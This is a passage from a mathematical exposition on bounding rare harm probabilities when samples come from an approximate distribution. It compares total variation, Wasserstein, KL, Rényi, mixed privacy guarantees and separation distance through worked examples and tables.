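However, the worst case becomes less informative for rarer events. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) studies a W₂ ball of radius δ around a standard normal distribution. As the distance R to the harmful set grows, the set's worst-case probability eventually falls no faster than δ²/R², while its probability under the normal distribution falls exponentially. In one of the paper's two-dimensional examples, with δ = 0.001, the worst case enlarges the harmful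 set by 0.0027 when R = 2 and by 0.52 when R = 5. At R = 5, the worst-case probability is 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ under the normal distribution.

Heavy-tailed baselines lead to a similar result. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, show that when the baseline's tail follows a power law with a finite mean, the worst-case probability of exceeding x over a W₁ ball of radius δ behaves like δ/x for large x, which matches the earlier W₁/L. This holds for any such power law, so far enough out the sampler's own tail no longer affects the bound. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, studies the size of extreme losses instead of their probability and finds that Wasserstein balls inflate them most when the baseline has light tails, which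 is also when the sampler's own estimates look most reassuring.

### When a margin makes sense

Using the inequality requires a distance that meaningfully measures how close an outcome is to harm. Physical quantities often provide one. A vehicle that passes a pedestrian at 1.1 metres is in nearly the same situation as one that passes at 1 metre, and engineers already design for temperatures and loads somewhat beyond the expected ones. In the insurance example, the margin is money held in reserve. Keeping the ruin probability below 1% takes 60 under the Brownian model and about 200 under the worst case, and an insurer can decide whether to pay the extra cost.

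The margin must also be small enough that normal operation stays outside it. If a robot routinely works 5 centimetres from people, a margin of 10 centimetres makes μ(A_r) close to 1 and the certificate useless.

The distance should be measured on the quantity that determines the harm, which may not be the quantity the sampler draws. Suppose the sampler draws the initial state of a simulation and the harm depends on the final state. If small differences double every day, an error of 10⁻⁹ in the initial state can grow to about 1 after thirty days. A Wasserstein bound on the initial state then has to be a billion times smaller than the margin we want at the end, even before we allow for any slack. For a chaotic system, this could rule out the approach.

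Other harms have no margin. A password is either correct or not, and changing one character in a program can turn a safe command into a destructive one. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) deals with systems whose components either work or fail, and treats the choice of distance and radius as crucial. A natural distance in such a system is the number of components whose states differ. Different states are then at least 1 apart, so a margin below 1 adds nothing to A. With r just below 1, the inequality for W₁ becomes p ≤ q + W₁, an additive bound like the one from total variation. The Orlicz–Wasserstein version still gives a small slack, about 10⁻⁷ for a distance of 0.25, but the distance can only be that small if the sampler's total-variation error is already at most about 10⁻⁷.

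## Which divergences bound a small probability, and how tightly

To bound a small probability, we need a measure of closeness that becomes large when the target's density is many times the sampler's, even if both densities are tiny. Total-variation distance depends on the difference between the densities, and Wasserstein distance on how far mass has to move, so neither does this. A family of measures called divergences depend on the density ratio,

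r(x) = π(x) / μ(x),

and differ mainly in how steeply the penalty rises with r. For some of them it rises so slowly that they are no better than total variation for rare events.

In this section the target comes first, as in D(π‖μ). Most divergences change if we swap the two distributions, and the swapped version protects against a different mistake.

### Definitions

An f-divergence is the average of some function of the density ratio under the sampler's distribution:

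D_f(π‖μ) = ∫ μ(x) · f(r(x)) dx.

The function f is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and f(1) = 0, so points where the densities agree contribute nothing. If π has mass where μ has none, we add that mass multiplied by the limit of f(t)/t as t grows, which may be infinite. Total-variation distance is the f-divergence with f(t) = ½|t − 1|. Three others are common:

| Divergence | f(t) | Written out |
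|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance, H² | ½(√t − 1)² | ½ ∫ (√π − √μ)² dx |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | t ln t | ∫ π ln(π/μ) dx |
| Chi-squared divergence, χ² | (t − 1)² | ∫ (π − μ)²/μ dx |

The Rényi divergence of order α averages the α-th power of the ratio and then takes a logarithm:

D_α(π‖μ) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln ∫ μ(x) · r(x)^α dx.

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect its main properties. It never decreases as α increases, so a bound at order 10 implies the same bound at order 2. Its limit at order 1 is the KL divergence, and at order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). As α goes to infinity, it becomes the max-divergence,

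D_∞(π‖μ) = ln (largest value of r(x)).

A max-divergence of 0.01 means that the target's density is nowhere more than about 1% above the sampler's.

The factor of ½ in the squared Hellinger distance follows *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to Falcon and Ring Signatures* (2026), while van Erven and Harremoës omit it. Several papers on rare events divide D_α by α. All the figures below use the definitions above.

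### Two coins

Suppose we know q and a bound D(π‖μ) ≤ ε. The data-processing inequality, which holds for all these divergences, says that if we put draws from both distributions through the same procedure, the divergence between the results is no larger than before. Let the procedure record whether a draw lies in A and discard everything else. Draws from π become flips of a coin that lands on "harm" with probability p, and draws from μ become flips of a coin that does so with probability q. The divergence between the coins is then at most ε. For an f-divergence, this means

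q · f(p/q) + (1 − q) · f((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ ε.

We can also check this directly. Within A, the average of r under μ is p/q. Since f is convex, the average of f(r) there is at least f(p/q) by Jensen's inequality, so the outcomes in A contribute at least q · f(p/q) to the divergence. The outcomes outside A give the other term in the same way.

No sharper bound is possible. The target used in the proof for total variation changes the total mass of A but keeps the proportions inside and outside A. Its density ratio is p/q everywhere in A and (1 − p)/(1 − q) everywhere else, so the averaging step holds with equality, and the divergence between the distributions equals the divergence between the coins. Every p that the coin inequality allows is therefore the true probability under some target within ε of μ, and we can find the best certificate by solving one equation for p.

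The same reduction is useful elsewhere in statistics. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) applies it to many pairs of distributions at once, each with its own event. *On Pairs of f-divergences and their Joint Range* (Harremoës and Vajda, 2010) shows that distributions on two points essentially determine how any two f-divergences constrain each other.

### The bound from each divergence

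For the squared Hellinger distance, the coin inequality is 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ≤ ε. If q is 0, p can be as large as 2ε − ε², almost twice the maximum under total variation for the same ε.

For the KL divergence, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ ε.

The second term is at least −p, so p · (ln(p/q) − 1) ≤ ε. A smaller q now lowers the upper bound on p, but only logarithmically.

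For chi-squared, the two terms combine into (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ε, which gives

p ≤ q + √(ε · q(1 − q)).

For the Rényi divergence, Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy*, give the two-outcome formula, which leads to

p^α q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α (1 − q)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)ε).

We can solve this numerically. For the max-divergence, the bound is p ≤ e^ε · q.

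The table gives the highest harm probability p that each guarantee allows when the sampler reports q = 10⁻¹² and the divergence is 0.01. The right-hand column gives the largest divergence that would still ensure p is at most one in a million for the same q.

| Guarantee | Highest p if the divergence is 0.01 | Largest divergence that certifies p ≤ 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.010 | 10⁻⁶ |
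| Squared Hellinger | 0.020 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| KL | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Chi-squared | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.69 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 12.3 |
| Max-divergence | 1.01 × 10⁻¹² | 13.8 |

A chi-squared divergence of 1 or a Rényi divergence of 12 is good enough here, although the first would normally count as a poor approximation and the second as a terrible one. The reported probability is a million times smaller than the threshold, and these divergences let us use that margin, while total variation doesn't.

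The entries in the first column aren't quite comparable, because a value of 0.01 means something different for each divergence. For common events, a KL divergence of 0.01 gives a weaker guarantee than a total-variation distance of 0.01. When q is ½, for example, the KL divergence allows p to be as high as 0.57, while the total-variation distance allows only 0.51.

### How steep the penalty has to be

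We can tell from f alone whether a divergence forces p towards zero along with q. Write t for p/q. The first term of the coin inequality is then

q · f(p/q) = p · f(t)/t.

As q shrinks with p fixed, t = p/q goes to infinity. If f(t)/t grows without bound, the term q f(t) = p f(t)/t eventually exceeds any ε, so p has to shrink too. If f(t)/t approaches a finite limit, p can be positive even when q is 0.

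For total variation and squared Hellinger distance, the limit of f(t)/t is ½. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrised relative of KL, it is about 0.35, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a harm probability of nearly 3% even when the sampler's probability is zero. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) shows that if f(0) and this limit are both finite, the divergence is at most their sum times the total-variation distance. Such a divergence is therefore small whenever the total-variation distance is small, and has the same weakness.

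For KL, f(t)/t is ln t, which grows without bound, but very slowly. With a KL divergence of 0.01, p can be as high as 1.6 × 10⁻³ when q is 10⁻⁶, 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is 10⁻¹², and 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ even when q is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Certifying that p is at most one in a million would require the sampler's probability q to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹. In practice it is easier to reduce the KL divergence, which has to be nearly as small as the harm probability we want to certify.

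Suppose an event has probability p under P and q under Q, and the Rényi divergence D_α(P‖Q) is at most some fixed positive constant. Whether p must go to zero with q depends on the order α. Below order 1, p can be positive even when q = 0, as with Hellinger distance. At order 1, which is the KL divergence, the upper bound on p shrinks like 1/log(1/q) as q goes to zero. Above order 1, it shrinks like a power of q.

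None of these guarantees, apart from the max-divergence, keeps p within a fixed multiple of q. Suppose we want to rule out p being a thousand times q. If p = 1000q, the first term of the coin inequality is q · f(1000), which goes to zero with q, and so does the second term. For a rare enough event, a factor of a thousand is therefore always possible, and the same goes for any other factor. A bound of the form p ≤ Cq for every event requires the density ratio itself to be at most C. Otherwise we could take A to be the region where the ratio exceeds C, and the bound would fail there. (For one particular harm, it is enough to bound the ratio on A.)

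A bounded ratio is a strong requirement, however. Even for two bell curves with the same width and slightly different centres, the ratio grows without bound in the tail. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, consider the requirement untenable in many applications. They fit a model to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, with a density that falls to zero like a power law as the lifetime approaches zero. Few of the batteries failed early, so the exponent is uncertain. Requiring a bounded ratio would exclude any target whose density falls to zero more slowly than the model's, and with it the possibility that early failures are much more common than the model implies.

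### Probability preservation

Rényi divergences of finite order are a compromise. Both terms in their coin inequality are positive, so we can drop the second one and solve for p:

p ≤ (e^D · q)^((α−1)/α), where D = D_α(π‖μ).

In *Rényi Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2017) calls this inequality "probability preservation" and takes it from earlier work in lattice cryptography. He proves it with Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product.

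The exponent is the price of using a finite order. At α = 2 it is ½, so a reported probability of 10⁻¹² certifies only about 10⁻⁶, and half of the zeros are gone. At α = 10 it is 0.9, and we lose a tenth of them. For a divergence of 0.01, the inequality gives:

| Order α | Exponent | Highest p when q = 10⁻¹² | q needed to certify p ≤ 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹³ |
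| 4 | 0.75 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The inequality is exact in the extreme case where the target is the sampler's distribution conditioned on A. Then p is 1 and the Rényi divergence is ln(1/q) at every order, as van Erven and Harremoës note, so the right-hand side is also 1. The inequality is loose when the divergence is small. Mironov points out that p ought to approach q as D goes to zero, but the bound falls only to q^((α−1)/α). The bound from the full coin inequality does approach q. At D = 0.01, it is 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶ for order 2, but only 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ instead of 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ for order 10.

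Mironov works through an example with α = 10 and D = 0.1. A probability of 0.001 can rise to 0.00218, just over double, and a probability of 10⁻⁶ can rise to 4.36 × 10⁻⁶. He considers this kind of guarantee harder to use than a fixed factor, since we need to know the baseline probability to tell how much it might increase. This is hardly a drawback for a harm certificate, because we get the baseline probability, q, from the sampler.

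The highest order available is not always the best choice, because D_α rises with α and may become infinite. For the earlier sampler, whose standard deviation is 10% too small, the Rényi divergence is finite only for orders below about 5.26. For the event above 4.75, where q is 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, an order of 5.1 gives p ≤ 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, about twice the true value of one in a million. The max-divergence is infinite for this pair, so it gives no bound.

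If two bell curves differ only in their centres, by v standard deviations, then D_α = αv²/2 at every order. Putting this into the inequality and choosing the best α gives

p ≤ q · exp(v√(2M) − v²/2), where M = ln(1/q).

For a one-in-a-million event and v = 0.1, the best order is about 53 and the bound is 1.68 times q. If the event is that the outcome exceeds a threshold, shifting the curve by 0.1 multiplies the event's probability by 1.63, so the bound is only slightly loose.

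### Bounds for rare events

Researchers who study rare events have used Rényi divergences to bound small probabilities for some time. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, derive upper and lower bounds on the probability of any event under an uncertain model, given its probability under a simpler one. Their upper bound is equivalent to probability preservation, and their lower bound uses the divergence with its arguments swapped.

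One of the paper's examples is a Brownian path that starts at 0 and exceeds 4 within one unit of time. Without drift, the probability is 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. If the real process has an unknown drift that may depend on the current position but never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, the Rényi divergence of order α is at most 0.005α. With the best orders, around 44, the bounds put the true probability between 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. For constant drifts of −0.1 and 0.1, the exact probabilities are 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 9.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the interval is only slightly wider than it has to be. It also covers position-dependent drifts, for which there is usually no simple formula.

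This example also allows a fairer comparison of the divergences, because we can calculate each of them for the same two processes. With a constant drift of 0.1:

| Guarantee | Value | Highest p it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| KL | 0.005 | 0.0020 |
| Rényi, order 44 | 0.22 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| (exact probability) | | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The Rényi divergence is the largest of the three numbers and gives by far the best certificate.

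Atar and colleagues also consider a queue that overflows its buffer. Rényi divergences of order α add up over independent time steps, so a divergence of d per step becomes nd over n steps. The overflow probability under the simple model falls roughly like e^(−cn). The true probability is then at most about e^(−(c−d)n(α−1)/α). Because nd and cn are both proportional to n, this bound keeps falling exponentially as n grows, as long as d is less than c.

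The sensitivity bound of Dupuis and colleagues, which limits how fast the logarithm of a rare probability can change with a parameter, comes from the same inequalities. For a bell curve's mean it was √(2M), and the formula above gives the same rate when v is small. Their general bound for an increase is the smallest value, over a > 0, of

(H(a) + M) / a,

where H(a) = ln E[e^(a·s)] and s, known as the score, is the derivative of the log-density with respect to the parameter. For a decrease, they replace a by −a inside H. The Cramér–Rao bound uses only the variance of the score, whereas H depends on its whole distribution, including the tails.

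Applying this bound to an exponential distribution with rate 1 shows how much looser it is when the tail is heavier than a bell curve's. For one-in-a-million events, a small increase in the rate reduces the probability by at most 16.7 times the percentage increase in the rate, so a 1% increase reduces it by at most about 17%. The probability that the outcome exceeds 13.8 is about one in a million, and the actual factor for that event is 13.8. The Cramér–Rao bound on the factor is again 1,000.

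Birrell and colleagues explain that KL does so much worse because it is the average of ln r under the target, and a large ratio on a small set hardly affects an average. The Rényi divergences of all orders together determine the average of e^(λ ln r) for every λ > 0, and therefore all the moments of ln r. Birrell and colleagues find that the KL-based bound is often better for common events, but the Rényi-based bounds are better for sufficiently rare ones. They suggest using whichever bound is smaller, since computing both takes little computation.

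### Allowing a small exception

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics without revealing whether any particular person's record is in the database. It compares the distribution of the published output with and without the record. The strict version bounds the max-divergence between the two. Because common methods such as adding Gaussian noise cannot meet that standard, practitioners often use a mixed guarantee, which in our notation is

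p ≤ e^η · q + δ for every event A.

Privacy researchers write ε for η and require the same inequality with the distributions swapped. For harm probabilities, the guarantee bounds the ratio of p to q except for a small amount of mass, so p can still be as high as δ when q is 0. With η = 0 the guarantee is the same as a total-variation bound of δ, and increasing η doesn't lower that limit. Balle and colleagues treat the guarantee as a bound on an f-divergence, the largest value of π(A) − e^η μ(A) over events A. Here f(t) is t − e^η when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so f(t)/t approaches 1 as t grows and, by the test above, p need not vanish with q.

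Mironov makes the same criticism about privacy guarantees. With probability δ, the system might leak slightly more than the guarantee allows or expose a person's secret completely, and η and δ don't distinguish these cases. Similarly, a sampler whose standard deviation is 10% too small meets the guarantee with η = 1 and δ = 0.0004, and so does one that misses a distant peak with mass 0.0004. The narrow sampler's probability of exceeding 4.75 is about sixteen times too low. If the missed peak lies in the harmful region, the true probability is at least 0.0004, about four hundred times the one in a million that a sampler with the correct width would give.

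The guarantee becomes much more useful if we have several pairs of η and δ instead of one. For the narrow sampler, with q = 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ and a true probability of 10⁻⁶, we get:

| η | Smallest valid δ | Certificate e^η · q + δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The best certificate, at η = 3, is slightly better than the one from the Rényi divergence. For the sampler that misses the peak, δ would stay close to 0.0004 in all these rows. So the mixed guarantee can certify that a harm is rare if someone proves the guarantee with a δ below the acceptable probability. Privacy researchers usually make δ much smaller than one over the number of people in the database, a threshold that doesn't depend on how much harm is acceptable.

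A Rényi bound supplies a whole range of such pairs. Mironov shows that if the divergence of order α is D, the mixed guarantee holds for every δ between 0 and 1 with

η = D + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1).

With α = 10, D = 0.01 and q = 10⁻¹², choosing δ = 10⁻⁵ bounds the probability by 10⁻⁵, while δ = 10⁻¹¹ bounds it by 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Balle and colleagues improve the conversion. They also prove that the mixed guarantee depends only on the probabilities of single events, whereas no finite number of outcomes determines a Rényi divergence in general. A Rényi bound is therefore stronger than we need to bound the probability of an individual harm, though it may be easier to prove.

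### Small KL divergence, large Rényi divergence

Most convergence proofs for samplers bound the total-variation distance, KL divergence or Wasserstein distance. Liu and colleagues prove that these bounds cannot, in general, be converted into bounds on the Rényi divergence. For any order α > 1, any ε > 0 and any M, there are two distributions whose total-variation distance, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance are all below ε but whose Rényi divergence of order α is above M.

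Two coins are enough to see why. Give the target a harm probability of p and the sampler a much smaller one, q = e^(−1/√p). The total-variation distance is less than p, and the KL divergence is less than √p. If the two outcomes are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance W₁ is also less than p. The Rényi divergence is at least

1/√p − (α/(α − 1)) · ln(1/p),

which goes to infinity as p goes to zero. For p = 10⁻⁶, the total-variation and W₁ distances are about 10⁻⁶ and the KL divergence is about 0.001, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 972.

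Liu and colleagues illustrate the result with a standard normal sampler that misses a small, distant peak. If the peak is at 10 and has a mass of 0.001, the KL divergence is 0.042 and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 86. Reducing the mass to 10⁻⁶ lowers the KL divergence to 0.000035, but the Rényi divergence only to 72. The KL divergence is roughly proportional to the missed mass, while the Rényi divergence depends on the logarithm of that mass, so a proof that the Rényi divergence is small would rule out the mistake even for a very small peak.

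A large Rényi divergence isn't always a problem, though. It can be infinite just because the target gives some region a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the sampler gives it none. We can safely ignore that region when deciding whether a harm is rarer than one in a million. The mixed guarantee handles this case better, since a δ of 10⁻³⁰ covers the whole discrepancy.

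## The direction in which a divergence must be small

All the certificates so far use the target-first divergence, D(π‖μ). Most convergence theorems for Markov chains instead bound the sampler-first divergence, D(μ‖π). The two can differ greatly. For rare events, a small sampler-first divergence of any order gives an upper bound on p that is hardly better than the total-variation bound.

### What a sampler-first bound proves

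If we swap π and μ in the probability-preservation inequality, it limits q in terms of p. Solving for p gives

p ≥ e^(−D) · q^(α/(α−1)), where D = D_α(μ‖π).

This is a lower bound, so it can show that an action is dangerous. Suppose the acceptable probability is 10⁻⁴, the sampler's probability is q = 0.001, and the sampler-first divergence of order 10 is at most 0.1. Then p is at least 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, and we should reject the action. But if the sampler's probability is 0, the bound is also 0 and doesn't constrain p. Mironov gives the lower and upper bounds together because differential privacy limits the divergence in both directions. For a sampler and its target, we usually have a limit in only one direction.

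To get an upper bound on p from a sampler-first guarantee, we have to look at the complement of A. If the sampler-first max-divergence is η, then μ(B) ≤ e^η · π(B) for every event B. Taking B to be "no harm" gives 1 − q ≤ e^η · (1 − p), and therefore

p ≤ (1 − e^(−η)) + e^(−η) · q.

For η = 0.01, the first term is 0.00995, and it remains even when q is 0. The result therefore has an additive error even though we bounded a density ratio everywhere.

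No better bound is possible. The sampler-first max-divergence is at most η exactly when we can write the target as

π = e^(−η) · μ + (1 − e^(−η)) · ν

for some distribution ν, because the guarantee says that π − e^(−η) · μ is nowhere negative, and we can rescale whatever is left over into a distribution. Nothing restricts ν, so all of it could lie in A. A sampler that misses a small peak fits this description perfectly.

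Changing the order of the Rényi divergence doesn't help either. When q = 0 and the sampler-first divergence is at most ε, the coin inequality reduces to p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) for every order above 1, and for the KL divergence too. Certifying a harm probability of at most one in a million therefore requires a divergence of at most about one in a million.

### The two-peak example in both directions

In the two-peak example, the target is 0.99 · N(0,1) + 0.01 · N(10,1) and the sampler draws from N(0,1). The sampler's density is never more than 1/0.99 times the target's, so the sampler-first max-divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. The other direction is very different:

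| Divergence | Sampler-first, D(μ‖π) | Target-first, D(π‖μ) |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.010 | 0.44 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.010 | 90.8 |
| Max-divergence | 0.010 | infinite |

Someone who saw only the first column would not suspect that the sampler misses a whole peak.

Bou-Rabee and colleagues also give a value of at least 90 for the order-2 divergence between these two curves, but with the roles swapped, so theirs is the sampler-first divergence. A bound on it would rule out false alarms, such as a report of 1% when the true probability is about 10⁻¹², but the sampler could still miss a real danger.

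### A diffusion started at the peak

The problem doesn't require a second peak, or even an imperfect algorithm. Langevin diffusion is a continuous random process that drifts towards regions of higher density while noise pushes it around. For a standard normal target in one dimension, it is also known as the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process and follows

dX = −X dt + √2 dW,

where W is Brownian motion. If we start it at 0, the peak of the target, its distribution at time t is exactly N(0, 1 − e^(−2t)). The bell curve widens towards the target's but is always slightly too narrow.

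The sampler's density exceeds the target's by the largest factor at 0, where the ratio is 1/√(1 − e^(−2t)). The sampler-first max-divergence is the logarithm of that, which is finite at any positive time and soon becomes tiny. In the other direction, the ratio is

π(x)/μ(x) = √(1 − e^(−2t)) · exp(x² / (2(e^(2t) − 1))),

which grows without limit as x moves away from 0. To find the target-first Rényi divergence of order α, we average the α-th power of this ratio under μ. The power grows like exp(αx² / (2(e^(2t) − 1))), while the density of μ falls like exp(−e^(2t)x² / (2(e^(2t) − 1))). The average is finite only if α is less than e^(2t).

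| Time t | Total variation | Sampler-first max-divergence | Target-first Rényi finite for orders below | Factor by which P(X > 8) is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 2.7 | 150 million |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.073 | 7.4 | 160 |
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0092 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 403 | 1.08 |

At t = 1, the true probability of exceeding 8 is 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the reported probability is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁸. The sampler-first max-divergence gives an upper bound of only 0.07 on the true probability, while the target-first Rényi divergence of order 7.3 gives 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, about twice the true value. At a more realistic threshold of 4.75, which the target exceeds about once in a million draws, the reported probability is too low by a factor of 6.3.

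This is a reasonable sampler, because its error shrinks quickly with time. But the target-first max-divergence is infinite at every finite time, so no constant multiple of the sampler's probability bounds the target's probability for every event.

Starting too wide reverses the situation. If the process starts from a bell curve with standard deviation 2, its variance at t = 1 is 1.41, and the target's density is at most 1.19 times the sampler's everywhere, so p ≤ 1.19q for every event, however rare. The factor multiplies across dimensions, so with 100 independent coordinates it is about 25 million at t = 1 but falls to 1.05 by t = 4. Here we knew the target's width in advance. For an unfamiliar posterior, it may be hard to find a starting distribution that covers every region the target does.

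### Separation distance

Probabilists who study card shuffling and other random walks have long used a one-sided measure that points the right way for a harm certificate. The separation distance is

sep(μ, π) = max over x of (1 − μ(x)/π(x)).

It measures the largest proportion by which the sampler underestimates the probability of any single outcome. If it is at most s, then μ(A) ≥ (1 − s) · π(A) for every event, so

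p ≤ q / (1 − s).

Even a separation distance s as large as 0.5 guarantees that the true probability of harm is at most double the reported one. The target-first max-divergence is −ln(1 − s), so each measure can be computed from the other. *Strong stationary times for features of random walks* (2019) points out that an upper bound on separation is stronger than the same bound on total variation.

If a sampler is within 0.01 of the target in total variation, its draws can be paired with the target's so that they agree at least 99% of the time, but the disagreements may occur precisely when the target would have produced harm. A separation distance of 0.01 rules this out, because the sampler's distribution can then be written as μ = 0.99π + 0.01ν, where π is the target and ν is some other distribution. Sampling from μ is equivalent to drawing from π with probability 0.99 and from ν otherwise,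 so every harmful outcome keeps at least 99% of its probability under the target.

One way to prove such a bound is to find a strong stationary time, a random time τ at which the chain's state follows the target distribution and is independent of τ. The separation distance after t steps is then at most the probability that τ > t. *Lecture 12* (2001), from a course on random walks, states this theorem of Aldous and Diaconis for uniform targets and adds that some choice of τ always makes the bound exact.

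The notes also show why independence matters. If a random walk on a circle of points stops when it reaches a point chosen at random, its stopping point is uniformly distributed. But if it stops early, that point is more likely to be near the start, so the walk's position need not be uniform given that it has stopped by time t.

A card shuffle shows how strong the guarantee can be. In each round, every card in a 52-card deck gets a random bit, and the cards with a 0 move to the top, with the order within each group unchanged. After k rounds, each card has a k-bit label, and the labels determine the order of the deck apart from ties. Once all the labels differ, every order is equally likely by symmetry, regardless of how many rounds that took. The labels all differ after 14 rounds with probability 0.922, so each of the 52! ≈ 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders has at least 92.2% of its correct probability.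 If "harm" were a single one of those orders, we could still certify that its correct probability is at most 8.5% above the reported value.

Aldous and Diaconis showed that running a reversible chain on a finite state space for twice as long converts a total-variation guarantee into a separation guarantee, provided that the total-variation bound holds from every starting state. A chain is reversible if, at stationarity, it moves from x to y as often as from y to x. The simple accept-or-reject sampler for theories is reversible if its proposals are equally likely in both directions.

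Write Pᵗ(x, z) for the probability of being at z after t steps from x. We split a path of 2t steps from x to y at its midpoint z and use reversibility to turn the second half around:

P²ᵗ(x, y)/π(y) = Σ_z Pᵗ(x, z) · Pᵗ(y, z)/π(z)

≥ (Σ_z √(Pᵗ(x, z) · Pᵗ(y, z)))²

≥ (1 − TV(Pᵗ(x, ·), Pᵗ(y, ·)))².

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because √(ab) is at least the smaller of a and b, and the sum of the smaller probabilities is the overlap between the two distributions. If after t steps the chain is within ε of the target from every start, then any two starts lead to distributions within 2ε of each other. The separation distance after 2t steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − 2ε)², which is less than 4ε.

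With ε = 0.01, this gives p ≤ 1.04q for every event. A total-variation bound that left a one-in-a-million harm completely undetermined has become a relative error of 4%, at the cost of doubling the computation. (A further theorem bounds the density ratio on both sides.)

The condition is restrictive because it must hold from every start. In the two-peak example, a chain that starts in the large peak and never leaves it is within 0.01 of the target, but one stuck in the small peak is 0.99 away. Any proof that covers both starts has to show that the chain moves between the peaks. The Langevin diffusion fails the condition for another reason. A process that starts at x₀ has mean x₀e^(−t), so at any fixed time it is still far from the target if it started far enough out. This is common on unbounded spaces, where convergence theorems usually assume a particular start or a reasonably good one.

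### Warm starts

Much of the theory uses the sampler-first direction because many fast samplers need a good starting distribution. Bou-Rabee and colleagues explain that if an accept-or-reject chain starts far in the tail of a high-dimensional target, it may reject nearly every proposal and take a very long time to reach the region where most of the mass is. The starting distribution must therefore put very little mass where the target has very little.

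A warm start meets this requirement. The strictest form of warm start requires the starting distribution μ₀ to satisfy μ₀(B) ≤ M · π(B) for every event B, which bounds the sampler-first max-divergence. Because π is stationary, the inequality also holds after every later step. Suppose the chain moves well except in a set of states that has probability 10⁻⁹ under the target π. With M = 1,000, the chance of being in that set at any given step is at most 10⁻⁶. The start can miss part of the target, since the chain can get there later.

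Bou-Rabee and colleagues study a two-phase strategy built on this idea. The first phase runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that simulates a particle moving across the density, without an accept-or-reject step. Simulating the motion in discrete steps leaves a small permanent bias. The second phase starts from the result and adds the accept-or-reject step, which removes the bias. They prove KL and Rényi bounds for the first phase. To their knowledge, nobody had proved Rényi bounds for it, or even for an idealised version that follows the particle's motion exactly. To bound the bias, they compare one step of the discretised sampler with one step of the exact process, in that order. The order matters because these divergences are not symmetric and do not satisfy the triangle inequality.

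The sampler-first KL divergence is also convenient to use, because it is an average under μ, which we can draw from, and the unknown normalising constant only adds a constant to it. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated posterior, usually minimises this divergence for that reason. The fitted distribution can then leave out a small peak of the posterior with little increase in the divergence.

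### Lattice signatures

Cryptographers put the sampler first for a different reason: they deploy its output. A digital signature proves that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. In many schemes designed to withstand quantum computers, signing involves random draws from a bell curve restricted to the points of a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. The security proof shows that forging a signature is extremely unlikely if the draws follow the ideal distribution π. Real devices draw from an approximation μ, so the proof must also show that forgery remains unlikely under μ, which requires a small D(μ‖π).

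In a harm check, we know the probability under μ and want the one under π, so we need the opposite of the cryptographers' direction. But if an AI system sampled its actions from an approximation to a policy that someone had proved safe, we would need the same direction as the cryptographers.

The probabilities in cryptography are far smaller than in any safety case. At a security level of 192 bits, an attacker's running time divided by the probability of success must be at least 2¹⁹², so a quick attack may succeed with a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵⁸. Bai, Lepoint and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography*, point out that an argument based on statistical distance, the cryptographers' name for total variation, works only if the distance is smaller than the success probabilities involved.

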